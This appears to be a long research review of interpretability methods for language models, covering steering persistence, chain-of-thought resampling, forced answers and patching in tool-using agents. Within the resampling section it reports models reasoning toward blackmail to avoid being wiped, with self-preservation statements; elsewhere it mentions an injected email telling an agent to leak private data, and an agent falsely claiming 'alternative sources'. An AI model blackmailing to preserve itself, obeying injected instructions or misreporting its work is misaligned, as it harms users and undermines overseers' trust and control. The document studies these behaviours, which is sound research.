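A language model also takes the tokens it has already written as input for the next one. If a researcher steers it at one token and then stops, the edit can still affect later tokens through the cache, which holds keys and values computed from the edited activity. It can also affect them through the text, if it changed which words the model wrote.

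Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four language models for one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. They tried to make the models refuse harmful requests, change the sentiment or politeness of their replies, and write the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or as plain text. Steering this briefly often kept much of the control gained by steering throughout the reply, and it usually reduced the models' accuracy less.

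In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, and the model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse the request. The generated text alone could explain the continued refusal, because a reply that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal. The maths results are harder to explain this way because long reasoning separates the edit from the formatting of the final answer, although the early reasoning might have contained a cue about the format. Zhu and Zhu say they cannot tell from their experiments whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the effect.

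They do give a reason to think that the cache could carry the edit's effect. They prove that, under certain conditions and with the rest of the model's activity held fixed, editing one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The steered token could therefore work like a short instruction that later tokens keep attending to. However, the proof covers attention at a single layer and does not show that this happens when the model generates text freely.

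One token also does not mean one weak push. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration. They also derive roughly how strong a single edit must be to replace edits of strength λ at several positions:

strength of the single edit = λ × (attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the single position)

If a later token attends equally to 128 steered positions, an edit to just one of them has to be 128 times as strong to have a similar effect on the attention output. Brief steering may therefore succeed partly because it concentrates the same total push in one place.

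### Holding the text fixed

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested the cache route more directly. The method adds a fixed direction to a reasoning model's activity at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, to steer it away from paragraphs that begin with doubts such as "Wait". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this reduced generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

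For the cache test, Vitenko took 789 steered answers, containing 1.93 million tokens, and ran the same text through the model twice, once with the edits at the paragraph breaks and once without them. The probability of the token immediately after an edited break changed by a median factor of 793. At all other positions, where the edits could act only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and the probability changed by less than 20% for 99.1% of tokens.

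This is evidence that the edits work mainly by changing what the model writes at the breaks. They have little direct effect on later tokens when the text is held fixed. Their total effect is much larger because a paragraph that begins with "Therefore" usually leads to different reasoning from one that begins with "Wait".

The cache may still matter at a few important points. Many tokens, such as the second half of a word, are nearly certain given the text before them, so an edit could hardly make them more likely. The other 0.9%, which change by more than 20%, come to about 22 tokens per answer. If the model chooses its next step at some of these tokens, the change could affect the rest of the answer.

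Vitenko also found that repeated steering still removed at least 99% of the doubting paragraphs between the 31st and 50th paragraphs of an answer. The edits therefore keep working when repeated, but this does not show that any single edit lasts that long. In a separate test, a single weak edit just before a "Wait" paragraph lowered the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random edit lowered it to 94.1%. That test covered only the start of the next paragraph.

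### An edit behind an unchanged word

An internal edit can also change later text even when the word at the edited position stays the same. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to apply a series of moves to a state and write the new state after each move. The state includes a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves.

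The researchers edited the model's internal activity at the token for this bit to represent the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect in about 2% of cases.

In the first version, cutting a single attention link from the next state back to the edited token removed 94% of the effect. The edit must therefore have reached the next token through the stored activity at the edited position, not through the visible text. In the second version, the route was more spread out, and cutting four links removed about 69% of the effect.

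Shih and colleagues also had the model write the states itself, made the edit once, and let the model finish. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited value in 72% of cases in the first version and 85% in the second. The edit's effect lasted through several later steps, but the cache may have carried it for only one of them. Once the model writes a state based on the edited value, the change is in the text, and later states can follow from that.

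This result probably differs from Vitenko's because the state-tracking model needs the previous state to compute the next one, while an old paragraph break is of little use for predicting a token in the middle of a paragraph. The training comparison supports this explanation. A model trained on the same moves, but only to predict the final state, followed the edited value no more often than chance, even though a probe could read the bit perfectly at the edited token.

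### Persistence across layers

Shih and colleagues also tested persistence across layers, which is different from persistence across time. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to a running total. A steering vector added at an early layer therefore stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

The researchers added a steering vector at its usual layer, then subtracted the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, its effect on the answer should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, across two models, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the vector was subtracted at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect therefore depended on the vector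 remaining present through most of the layers.

They found a similar dependence when they patched in activity from a prompt with correct examples of the task. Patching the last token of the prompt at every remaining layer gave the right answer for all 64 test prompts in each model. Patching it at one layer gave 1.4% of that improvement in Qwen and none in Llama.

These tests do not show how long steering lasts once the model starts writing. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 removes it from the residual stream, but the keys and values from earlier layers are already in the cache, and later tokens can still attend to them. Even an effect that needs the vector to be present through most layers can last for a whole reply if it makes the model begin with "Sorry", because the model generates the rest of the reply with that word in its context.

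### Does the text carry the effect?

The language-model results are compatible because they involve different edits and different routes. In Vitenko's experiment, generated text appears to carry most of the lasting effect. In the experiment by Shih and colleagues, the cache clearly carries the edit to the next state, and the text probably carries it after that. It is still unknown which route carries the effect of brief steering at the start of a reply.

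A version of component restoration could show whether the text or the cache carries the effect. After steering the last token of the prompt, a researcher could keep the first 100 words of the reply, recompute the cache from the prompt and those words without steering, and let the model continue. If the final answer still has the requested format, the text was enough to carry the effect. The researcher could also keep the steered token in the cache but replace the opening words with those from an unsteered reply. If the format still changes, the cache was enough. As in STORM, both may carry part of the effect. Vitenko's comparison is close to the first test, but it scored the tokens of an existing answer instead of letting the model write a new ending.

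## Resampling a language model's reasoning from intermediate points

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. It samples each token from probabilities that depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so the chain is a rollout whose state is text. A researcher can therefore stop at any sentence, feed the same text back in, and sample as many continuations as needed, without having to restore files or web pages. If the researcher inserts a sentence that the model could have written at that point, the continuations follow the same distribution as if the model had written it, which is not guaranteed for edits to a network's internal activity.

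### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use resampling to estimate how much each sentence affects the final answer. For a given sentence, they take four steps:

- Cut the chain just before the sentence and let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence.
- Discard the continuations whose replacement means much the same as the original.
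- Put the original sentence back and let the model continue 100 times from there.
- Compare the two distributions of final answers.

To compare meanings, they use a separate network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for pairs of sentences in their data. They compare the answers with the KL divergence:

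importance = Σ p(answer) · log(p(answer) / q(answer))

Here p is the distribution of answers after a different sentence, and q is the distribution after the original. Everything after the sentence is resampled in both cases, so resampling can create a false effect only through sampling noise.

The second step, filtering out continuations that repeat the sentence, can greatly change the estimated effect. Suppose that in 90 of 100 continuations the model writes much the same sentence again, and that the chance of a correct answer is 0.8 after this sentence and 0.3 after any other. Without the filter, the baseline is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so the sentence seems to add only 0.05. With the filter, it adds 0.5. The first figure is how much the chance of a correct answer rose when the model wrote the sentence, and the second is how much lower that chance would have been if the model had written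 something else. But the second figure is based on only about ten continuations, so its standard error is about 0.15.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, prefer the unfiltered comparison, partly because of this noise. They also replace the KL divergence with the change in the probability of a chosen answer, which is the advantage from reinforcement learning. One objection they raise is that the KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made the chosen answer more or less likely. If there are only two possible answers, a sentence that raises the chance of the correct one from 0.3 to 0.7 scores 0.34, and so does a sentence that lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3. Another objection is that changes among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. If the correct answer stays at 0.5 while two wrong answers swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.42, higher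 than for either sentence that changed the chance of the correct answer.

### Which sentences mattered

Bogdan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling a single chain takes roughly 30 million tokens if the continuations are about as long as the text they replace. The researchers ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

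Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The researchers also tried an older method, which interrupts the chain after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure. These results are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation the model does, while the calculation supplies the number it needs to answer immediately.

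One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. At sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 misses that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

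Bogdan and colleagues also tried to isolate direct effects. They blocked all attention to one sentence, kept the later text fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). The two methods should disagree somewhat, because resampling measures total effects.

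Du and colleagues covered far more chains, taking 1,800 responses from each of three Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode off, plus a smaller set with it on. They sampled 50 continuations at every step and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the original final answer by more than 0.1. In the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Expressions of uncertainty again ranked high in correct responses, but calculations did too when the reasoning mode was on. The contrast between planning and calculating may therefore not extend beyond the ten problems in *Thought Anchors*.

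It is also hard to tell which steps matter by reading them. In one chain, the model twice writes, in very similar words, that it may have made a mistake. Nothing changes the first time, but the second time it finds a sign error in a point's position, and the probability of its final answer rises from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained language models to pick out consequential steps from the text alone. Of the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55 to 60% were consequential in incorrect responses, but only 8 to 16% in correct ones.

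### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence tests little if the model writes the same thing again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how persistent an idea is. They resample from the sentence, find the closest match to it in the new continuation, and resample again from there if the match is similar enough. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds before it stops coming back.

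In Macar and colleagues' main case, a language model works as an assistant at a fictional company. It reads in the company's email that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive is having an affair. The researchers took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient, lasting about one to four rounds of resampling.

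Macar and colleagues then recalculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which its idea never returned. All kinds of sentence had scored similarly on the ordinary measure, but on the new one self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that planned the blackmail scored clearly higher. They conclude that the statements about survival probably did not drive the decision. They describe this as a null finding about the text, since a model could represent a goal internally even if the written statement had no effect.

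The high score for planning is harder to interpret because the new measure selects continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose half of all continuations end in blackmail whether or not a planning sentence is present, and the model always writes down the plan before carrying it out. If we keep only the continuations without a plan, none of them contains blackmail. The sentence then seems to account for all of the blackmail, even though removing it does not change how often blackmail occurs. This kind of selection would usually exaggerate an effect, so the near-zero result on self-preservation is less of a concern.

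### Hand-written edits and the model's own alternatives

In many earlier experiments, researchers inserted sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with ones the model produced when resampled at the same point. All the inserted sentences expressed something like doubt, an ethical concern or an alternative course. The handwritten sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, as did sentences from other models or from the same model's other chains. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour completely.

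The researchers also classified what the model wrote immediately after each insertion. The table shows the percentage of insertions that it simply ignored.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled at this point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

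The order reverses in the maths problems, where the model ignored its own alternatives most often, so hand-written edits aren't always weaker. Part of the difference in the blackmail case may come from how specific the sentences are. A hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, while a resampled "However, that's speculative" casts doubt on the plan the model has just proposed.

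### Influence without a decisive sentence

Sometimes no single sentence accounts for much of the effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, cut the chain off partway, and sampled 100 continuations from that point, repeating this for every possible cutoff.

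This is close to the test that could separate the effects of text and cache in the steering experiments, because the hint has been removed and can influence the answer only through the text it produced. The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the chain was kept, and the increase was usually gradual. Some increase would occur in any chain that ends in that answer, even without a hint, because later sentences contain more of the argument for it. But the gradual increase suggests that the hint biased many steps slightly. For instance, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

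In another case study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Macar and colleagues resampled only once from each sentence, but they used thousands of chains and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of invitations by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because the bar is lower for an interview than for a job. "Therefore, the answer is no" led to rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already made rejection about as likely.

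### What a forced answer measures

Resampling to the end takes a lot of compute, so many studies use forced answers to find out when a model settles on an answer. Okcu and colleagues did this with their grid-world agent. At up to 80 points in each chain, they added a fixed phrase to prompt for the next move and measured the probabilities of the four possible moves. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable move stays the same for the rest of the chain.

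Across 1,276 decisions, commitment came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, after the preferred move had changed an average of 6.0 times. The text also contained an explicit conclusion in 753 of these decisions, and in all but one of those, the forced move settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

However, the second half of the reasoning may still have been useful. The share of sentences that worked on the solution rose from 25% before commitment to 45% after it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also uses forced answers. It calls forced answers a "useful but not exhaustive" measure of commitment and warns against treating the later text as useless. Commitment was also not sudden. In 8.9% of cases, the preferred move changed at least once more after the eventual move had reached a probability above 0.9.

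The definition also depends on how one recorded chain turned out. Another continuation from the 49% point might have ended in a different move, and only resampling from there would show how often that happens. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines commitment differently, as the first point at which a forced answer is correct, even if the model later abandons that answer. The same chain can therefore have three different commitment points under these two definitions and the 98% rule in *Thought Anchors*.

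A forced answer may also create the preference that it is supposed to reveal. Okcu and colleagues compare only four moves, so one of them always ranks first, even if the model would have gone on to compare routes. The request can also start new computation, so the model may reach a conclusion only because someone asked for one. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that the model can draw on its internal activity from all the earlier text and gets a few more passes through the network before it answers.

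The clearest evidence on this comes from Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They took 90 points in a small reasoning model's chains of thought where the model gave the correct answer to a maths problem if made to answer immediately. At each point they inserted a sentence in which the model seems to admit an error and states a wrong answer.

| | Correct with the insertion | Correct without it |
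|---|---|---|
| Answer forced immediately | 32.2% | 100% |
| Answer after further reasoning | 93.6% | 94.4% |

The inserted sentence had a very large effect on the immediate answer but almost none on the final one, because the model nearly always corrected its answer later. An experimenter who only forced the model to answer immediately would wrongly conclude that the sentence had changed the final answer.

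In the grid-world text edits, one added sentence often switched the forced move. Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, and the forced move usually followed the reasoning. The move that belonged to the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the prompt. But they forced the move straight after each edit. If the agent had been able to keep reasoning, it might have returned to its original choice, as Zhou and colleagues' model did.

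Plotting the accuracy of forced answers against reasoning length can also make longer reasoning look harmful, because chains drop out of the average when they finish. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the chains still running improved by 8.5 points. Chains that were already correct tended to finish, and their removal lowered the average by 16.8 points.

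### Recovery from corrupted reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery on a much larger scale. They took correct chains from nine open models and altered each one at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The alterations included wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times. In most cases it still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Early alterations did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well.

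All nine models had already solved these problems, so they may often have been able to work out the answer again from the question. Results from switching models halfway through a chain support this, since success depended mostly on the ability of the model that finished it. The strongest model succeeded on 97.1% of logic problems when it took over from the weakest, but the weakest succeeded on only 67.1% when it took over from the strongest.

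An insertion can also change the reasoning substantially even when the final answer is correct. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning in all nine models by 53% to 665%. The models typically responded with a phrase such as "Wait", and expressions of doubt returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing the reasoning so far reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, even though it kept the meaning. About 15% of sentences in unaltered chains express doubt, compared with 7 to 8% in paraphrased chains, both before and after the cut. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the models continued in the more confident style and checked their work less. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning also became shorter. A sentence can therefore affect the outcome through its tone as well as its content, and an attribution method that only keeps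 replacements with a different meaning would miss the effect of tone.

Deleting one step often makes no difference either. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps were uninformative and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

### Edits that change what the model relies on

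Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found that an edit can itself reduce the model's reliance on the edited step. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For example, a chain might contain

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541

Researchers changed the second 511 in the model's written steps to 611 and checked whether its next result was 641, which follows from the edit, or still 541. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. This may mean that the model's later results depended only partly on the steps it wrote.

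To find out whether the edit had changed how the model worked, the researchers controlled its attention to earlier tokens. They recorded attention patterns from other addition problems and imposed them on the edited chains. The fixed format made this possible, because each step was always in the same place. For the second addition, the results were:

| Attention during the edited step | Followed the edit |
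|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited chains | 14.7% |
| Copied from unedited chains | 73.3% |

With its normal attention pattern, the model usually used the written number. The edit shifted attention away from that number, presumably towards a source that still gave the correct value, such as the first 511. Copying attention from other edited chains kept the rate low, so imposing a fixed pattern does not by itself explain the jump to 73.3%.

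This is good evidence that a simple edit can make a step look less important than it normally is. But the 73.3% doesn't cleanly measure normal reliance, because combining an edited number with attention from an unedited chain creates a state that wouldn't occur naturally. The other steps mostly showed weaker versions of the pattern, and addition is easy enough for the model to do without written working.

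Resampling avoids the problem because the model writes the replacement itself, but it can't test a step with no natural alternatives. If the model writes 511 every time, there is nothing to compare it with. The unfiltered measure gives the step a score of zero, and the filtered one has no continuations left. Du and colleagues accept the zero because, in their view, a fully predictable step adds no new information about the outcome. That seems reasonable for finding where a run could have gone differently. But someone who wants to know whether 541 was computed from 511 still has to edit the number, and should check whether the edit also changed what the model attended to.

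## Patching and probing inside tool-using language agents

Unlike a maths problem, a tool-using agent's situation changes as the model works, because each action returns a web page, a database record or an error message that the model did not write. Researchers developed patching and probing mostly on short, fixed prompts such as "The Louvre is in", and it is less clear how well these methods work on agents.

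### Three assumptions behind patching

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that standard patching relies on three assumptions, and that long agent runs weaken all of them:

- The mechanism is localised, so a few components and positions in the text account for the behaviour.
- The baseline is stable, so the researcher can compare two runs that differ in one controlled respect.
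- The system is closed, so everything that affects the result is inside the model.

These assumptions are reasonable for a grammar test. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The key to the cabinet is" differ at the noun, so the researcher knows where to start looking. An agent deciding where to click, by contrast, draws on the task, the page, the available actions and its own history. Its prompt grows after every action, so step 5 of one run rarely has a close counterpart in another. A website may also change overnight, so the same internal computation may lead to a different result. Aghzal and colleagues add that a failure may appear several steps after the decision that caused it, so a researcher who patches the step where it appears may be examining the wrong one.

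How serious the last two problems are depends on the outcome horizon. If the outcome is the agent's next action, the prompt already contains everything the environment has contributed, and the researcher can edit it to create a baseline. The problems become severe once the agent has acted and the environment has replied. Localisation, by contrast, can fail even within a single step.

### Web agents that choose missing page elements

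In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (November 2026) report the newest results from their study of a web agent. The paper discusses localisation and stable baselines but leaves out the closed system.

They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step the agent received a list of available actions and had to choose one. They called an action hallucinated if it was not on the list. In 300 runs the agent took 2,071 actions and hallucinated 32.6% of them. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not on the list. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead.

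To look for the responsible components, the researchers started with valid actions and disturbed one part of the network at a time. They added noise to individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multiplied the output of individual feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, by ten. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were strings like "VA R-1000000000...", which look nothing like the agent's natural errors. Therefore, even if disturbing a component breaks an action, that does not show that the component causes the natural failure.

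They then tried to repair the natural errors by changing many components at once. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. At those rates, the share of hallucinated actions would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across many components. That is plausible, but a weak repair doesn't prove it. Scaling outputs up and down is a crude edit, and there could be a small mechanism that needs a more specific correction.

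Searching for the responsible part of the prompt was only slightly more successful. When the agent wrote "Search", adding noise to the task description left the probability of that word at 0.67, while adding noise to the action list left it at 0.33. Restoring the original internal activity recovered up to 0.36. The list clearly affects the error, but the test doesn't isolate which property of the list matters. The largest recovery came from restoring the model's last layer. The output follows almost directly from that layer, so this result is probably weak evidence about where the computation happens.

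The November paper also reports that in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier in the run. Corrupting the action list did not change the agent's choice in those steps, because it could recover the element from its history. The corruption changed the choice only when the list was the only source of the element. The same intervention can therefore make the list look essential at one step and irrelevant at another.

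To create matched runs, the researchers removed the valid action the agent had chosen and ran the agent again. The agent then hallucinated in only 38% of cases. One step later, it chose the same element in the original and altered runs in 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared only about half their words. By then, swapping internal activity between the runs would no longer isolate one difference.

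This divergence is a problem for patching, but under re-execution it is part of the total effect of removing the action. Some of it may come from the live websites or from random sampling, since Aghzal and colleagues do not report how far two unaltered runs diverge. The 38% of pairs that do produce a hallucination may still be useful for patching, because their prompts differ by a single list entry at the step where the researchers removed the action, which is close to what patching requires. The paper reports no patching between them.

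### Predicting and steering the error

A linear probe could predict the error from the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has already committed to the error. The probe may instead detect a risky situation, such as a page without a search box, in which the agent has not yet settled on an action.

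They also steered the agent along the probe's direction. The selector in the table is the text that identifies a page element.

| Where and when they steered | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector, action list in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

Steering at the start of the selector worked far better than scaling components, but it was fragile. At twice the strength, it fixed no errors and broke 96.9% of valid actions. It also lost about a third of its benefit when the researchers presented the same kind of list as numbered lines instead of JSON. The percentages are consistent with fixing 35 of 41 errors in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one. These samples are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

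The agent writes a short thought between the end of the prompt and the selector. Steering before this thought was less effective, which fits with the agent not having decided yet, although the direction may just be less accurate at that position. Even the best result doesn't explain the error, because the direction might make the agent copy from the list more faithfully whatever caused the error.

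Testing one model with 7 billion parameters can show that these methods may fall short on a realistic failure, but not that they will for agents in general. A stronger model that rarely makes this mistake might make it for other reasons. In the earlier paper, Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one type of task, but they expect the same difficulties elsewhere.

### A tool decision that patching controls

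Patching does work very well for at least one decision in a model of similar size. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-8B begins its response with a tool call or ordinary text. They built pairs of prompts that differ in one verb. Asking the model to "write" a function leads to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function leads to a text reply. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast.

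Copying the activity at the last prompt position in layer 24 from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a tool call in every held-out pair. The researchers then averaged the difference in activity between the two prompts over 300 other pairs and used it as a steering vector in simulated customer-service runs, with 16 to 43 available tools and up to 15,690 tokens of context. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

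The vector therefore still has an effect in long runs, though a weaker one than in the matched prompts. Gong and colleagues measured only the next token, so they did not test whether the extra or missing call changed how the run ended. Choosing whether to call a tool is also simpler than choosing among dozens of page elements. A mechanism can be localised in an agent, but whether it is seems to depend on the decision.

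Patching between matched prompts can find only causes that differ between them. When Gong and colleagues removed the template that specifies how to format a tool call, the model almost stopped calling tools, and with the template alone, it nearly always called one. Patching between "write" and "discuss" could not have revealed the template's effect, because both prompts contain it. Likewise, comparing refund runs with and without the staff note can't reveal that a standing instruction makes the agent generous to everyone.

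### Carrying information and controlling action

An internal state carries information if later states reflect it, and it controls an action if changing the state changes what the agent does. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) found evidence that internal states carry information, but not that they control actions.

In one study, researchers recorded Qwen3-32B handling requests in a simulated shop. They counted a later tool call as dependent on an earlier one if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output reappeared in the later call's arguments. For example, a refund call would count as dependent on an order lookup if it reused the order number.

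Their probe takes the internal activity just after each of two calls and predicts whether the second depends on the first. It reached an AUC of 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls. However, shop tasks follow a routine, and a classifier given only the positions of the calls reached 0.792. Adding the tool names raised this to 0.823. The internal activity adds some information, but the probe's AUC is only 0.046 higher than this baseline. The probe also takes its second reading after the model has written the second call, so it may be detecting a copy that has already happened.

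For the patching test, Sun and Kazakov found 80 pairs of runs that used the same tools in the same order up to some point but differed in one dependency. They replaced the activity at the earlier call in one run with activity from the other, then applied the probe at a later, unpatched position. With the patch at layer 57, the probe's output moved towards the other run in 87.5% of pairs, by 0.0082 on average. The agent's next tool call did not move towards the other run in any pair, and the probability of the other run's call barely changed.

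The evidence for carrying is modest. Patching layer 41 moved the probe's output slightly in the wrong direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, patching later layers had larger effects, but they were only about as large as the average effect of a control patch at the input layer. The tool calls did not change in that model either.

The agent may use the dependency even though the patch didn't change its behaviour. The patch altered one layer at one position and left the earlier tool output in the text, where the model could still read it. The paired runs also used the same tools in the same order, so the patch was unlikely to make the agent switch tools. An effect was more likely to appear in the arguments passed to the tools.

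The definition of dependency also misses many of the reasons an agent acts. If the agent issues a refund because the carrier reports a delay, but copies nothing from the carrier's reply, the two calls count as unrelated. The probe is therefore better for tracing where an order number came from than for explaining why the agent gave a refund.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a model's internal activity before a tool call to predict whether the model needs a tool and how risky the call is. Removing the features behind these predictions changed the monitor's output, which is evidence about the monitor but not about the agent's action.

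### Scoring the history by likelihood

An investigator can also leave the internal activity alone and measure how likely each piece of the history made the action. Qian and colleagues do this by scoring each piece by its gain in log-probability. With invented values for the refund agent, the calculation looks like this:

| Newest piece | Log-probability of the refund | Gain | Probability multiplied by |
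|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | −9.0 | | |
| Agent's decision to open the file | −8.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Staff note | −3.0 | 5.5 | 245 |
| Order lookup | −2.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The staff note gets almost 90% of the total gain of 6.2. This makes it a good candidate for the cause, but the score doesn't show what the agent would have done without the note. The agent might have found another reason to issue the refund a few steps later.

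The scores depend on the order of the pieces. If the refund becomes likely only after the agent has read both the note and the carrier's report of a delay, whichever it reads second gets all the credit. Redundant evidence is also a problem, because the first piece to appear gets most of the credit.

The agent's own messages can also get credit for information that came from elsewhere. In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, a fitness coach recommends gentle exercise because the user had injured a knee. The coach's earlier reply about the injury gets the highest score, rather than the message in which the user reported it. The score may correctly identify which message carried the information, but it doesn't identify the source.

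The details of an action can affect its log-probability more than the decision to take it. If the refund call includes a five-digit order number, a model that has to guess the number has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right, a log-probability of −11.5. Revealing the number could raise the log-probability of the call by up to 11.5, twice the gain from the staff note. An investigator who wants to know why the agent chose a refund should score only the choice of tool.

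After finding the high-scoring pieces, Qian and colleagues score the sentences within them. They add two measures: how much the log-probability falls when they delete the sentence, and how the log-probability with the sentence alone compares with the full text. The full-text term cancels, which leaves

score = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | everything except the sentence)

This helps with redundancy. Deleting a repeated sentence makes little difference, but the sentence can still rank highly because it supports the action by itself.

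The test set consists of eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B, seven designed by the researchers and one taken from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In one run, an email tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send private data to a stranger, and the method correctly points to that text. In another, the agent fails to find a report, claims to have used "alternative sources" and writes a manual anyway. The user's description of the report gets the highest score, which suggests that the agent invented the rest from that description.

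Five people marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for deleting one sentence at a time. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, a difference of two. They measure only the choice of sentence within a piece that the first stage had already selected. The evidence that the first stage selects the right piece comes from the case descriptions.

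A larger benchmark gave less favourable results. Liu and colleagues compared attribution methods on questions about agent actions, using three small models in place of the agent's own. One baseline, PrefixDelta, appears from its name to be a score of this kind. With the three models, it ranked the correct source first in 26%, 0.1% and 7% of cases, compared with 45%, 32% and 34% for deleting one piece at a time. PrefixDelta still ranked the correct source in its top three in 42 to 57% of cases. This could happen if one piece, such as the opening instructions, nearly always ranked first. The results may be better when the agent's own model computes the probabilities.

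### Testing for irrelevant influences

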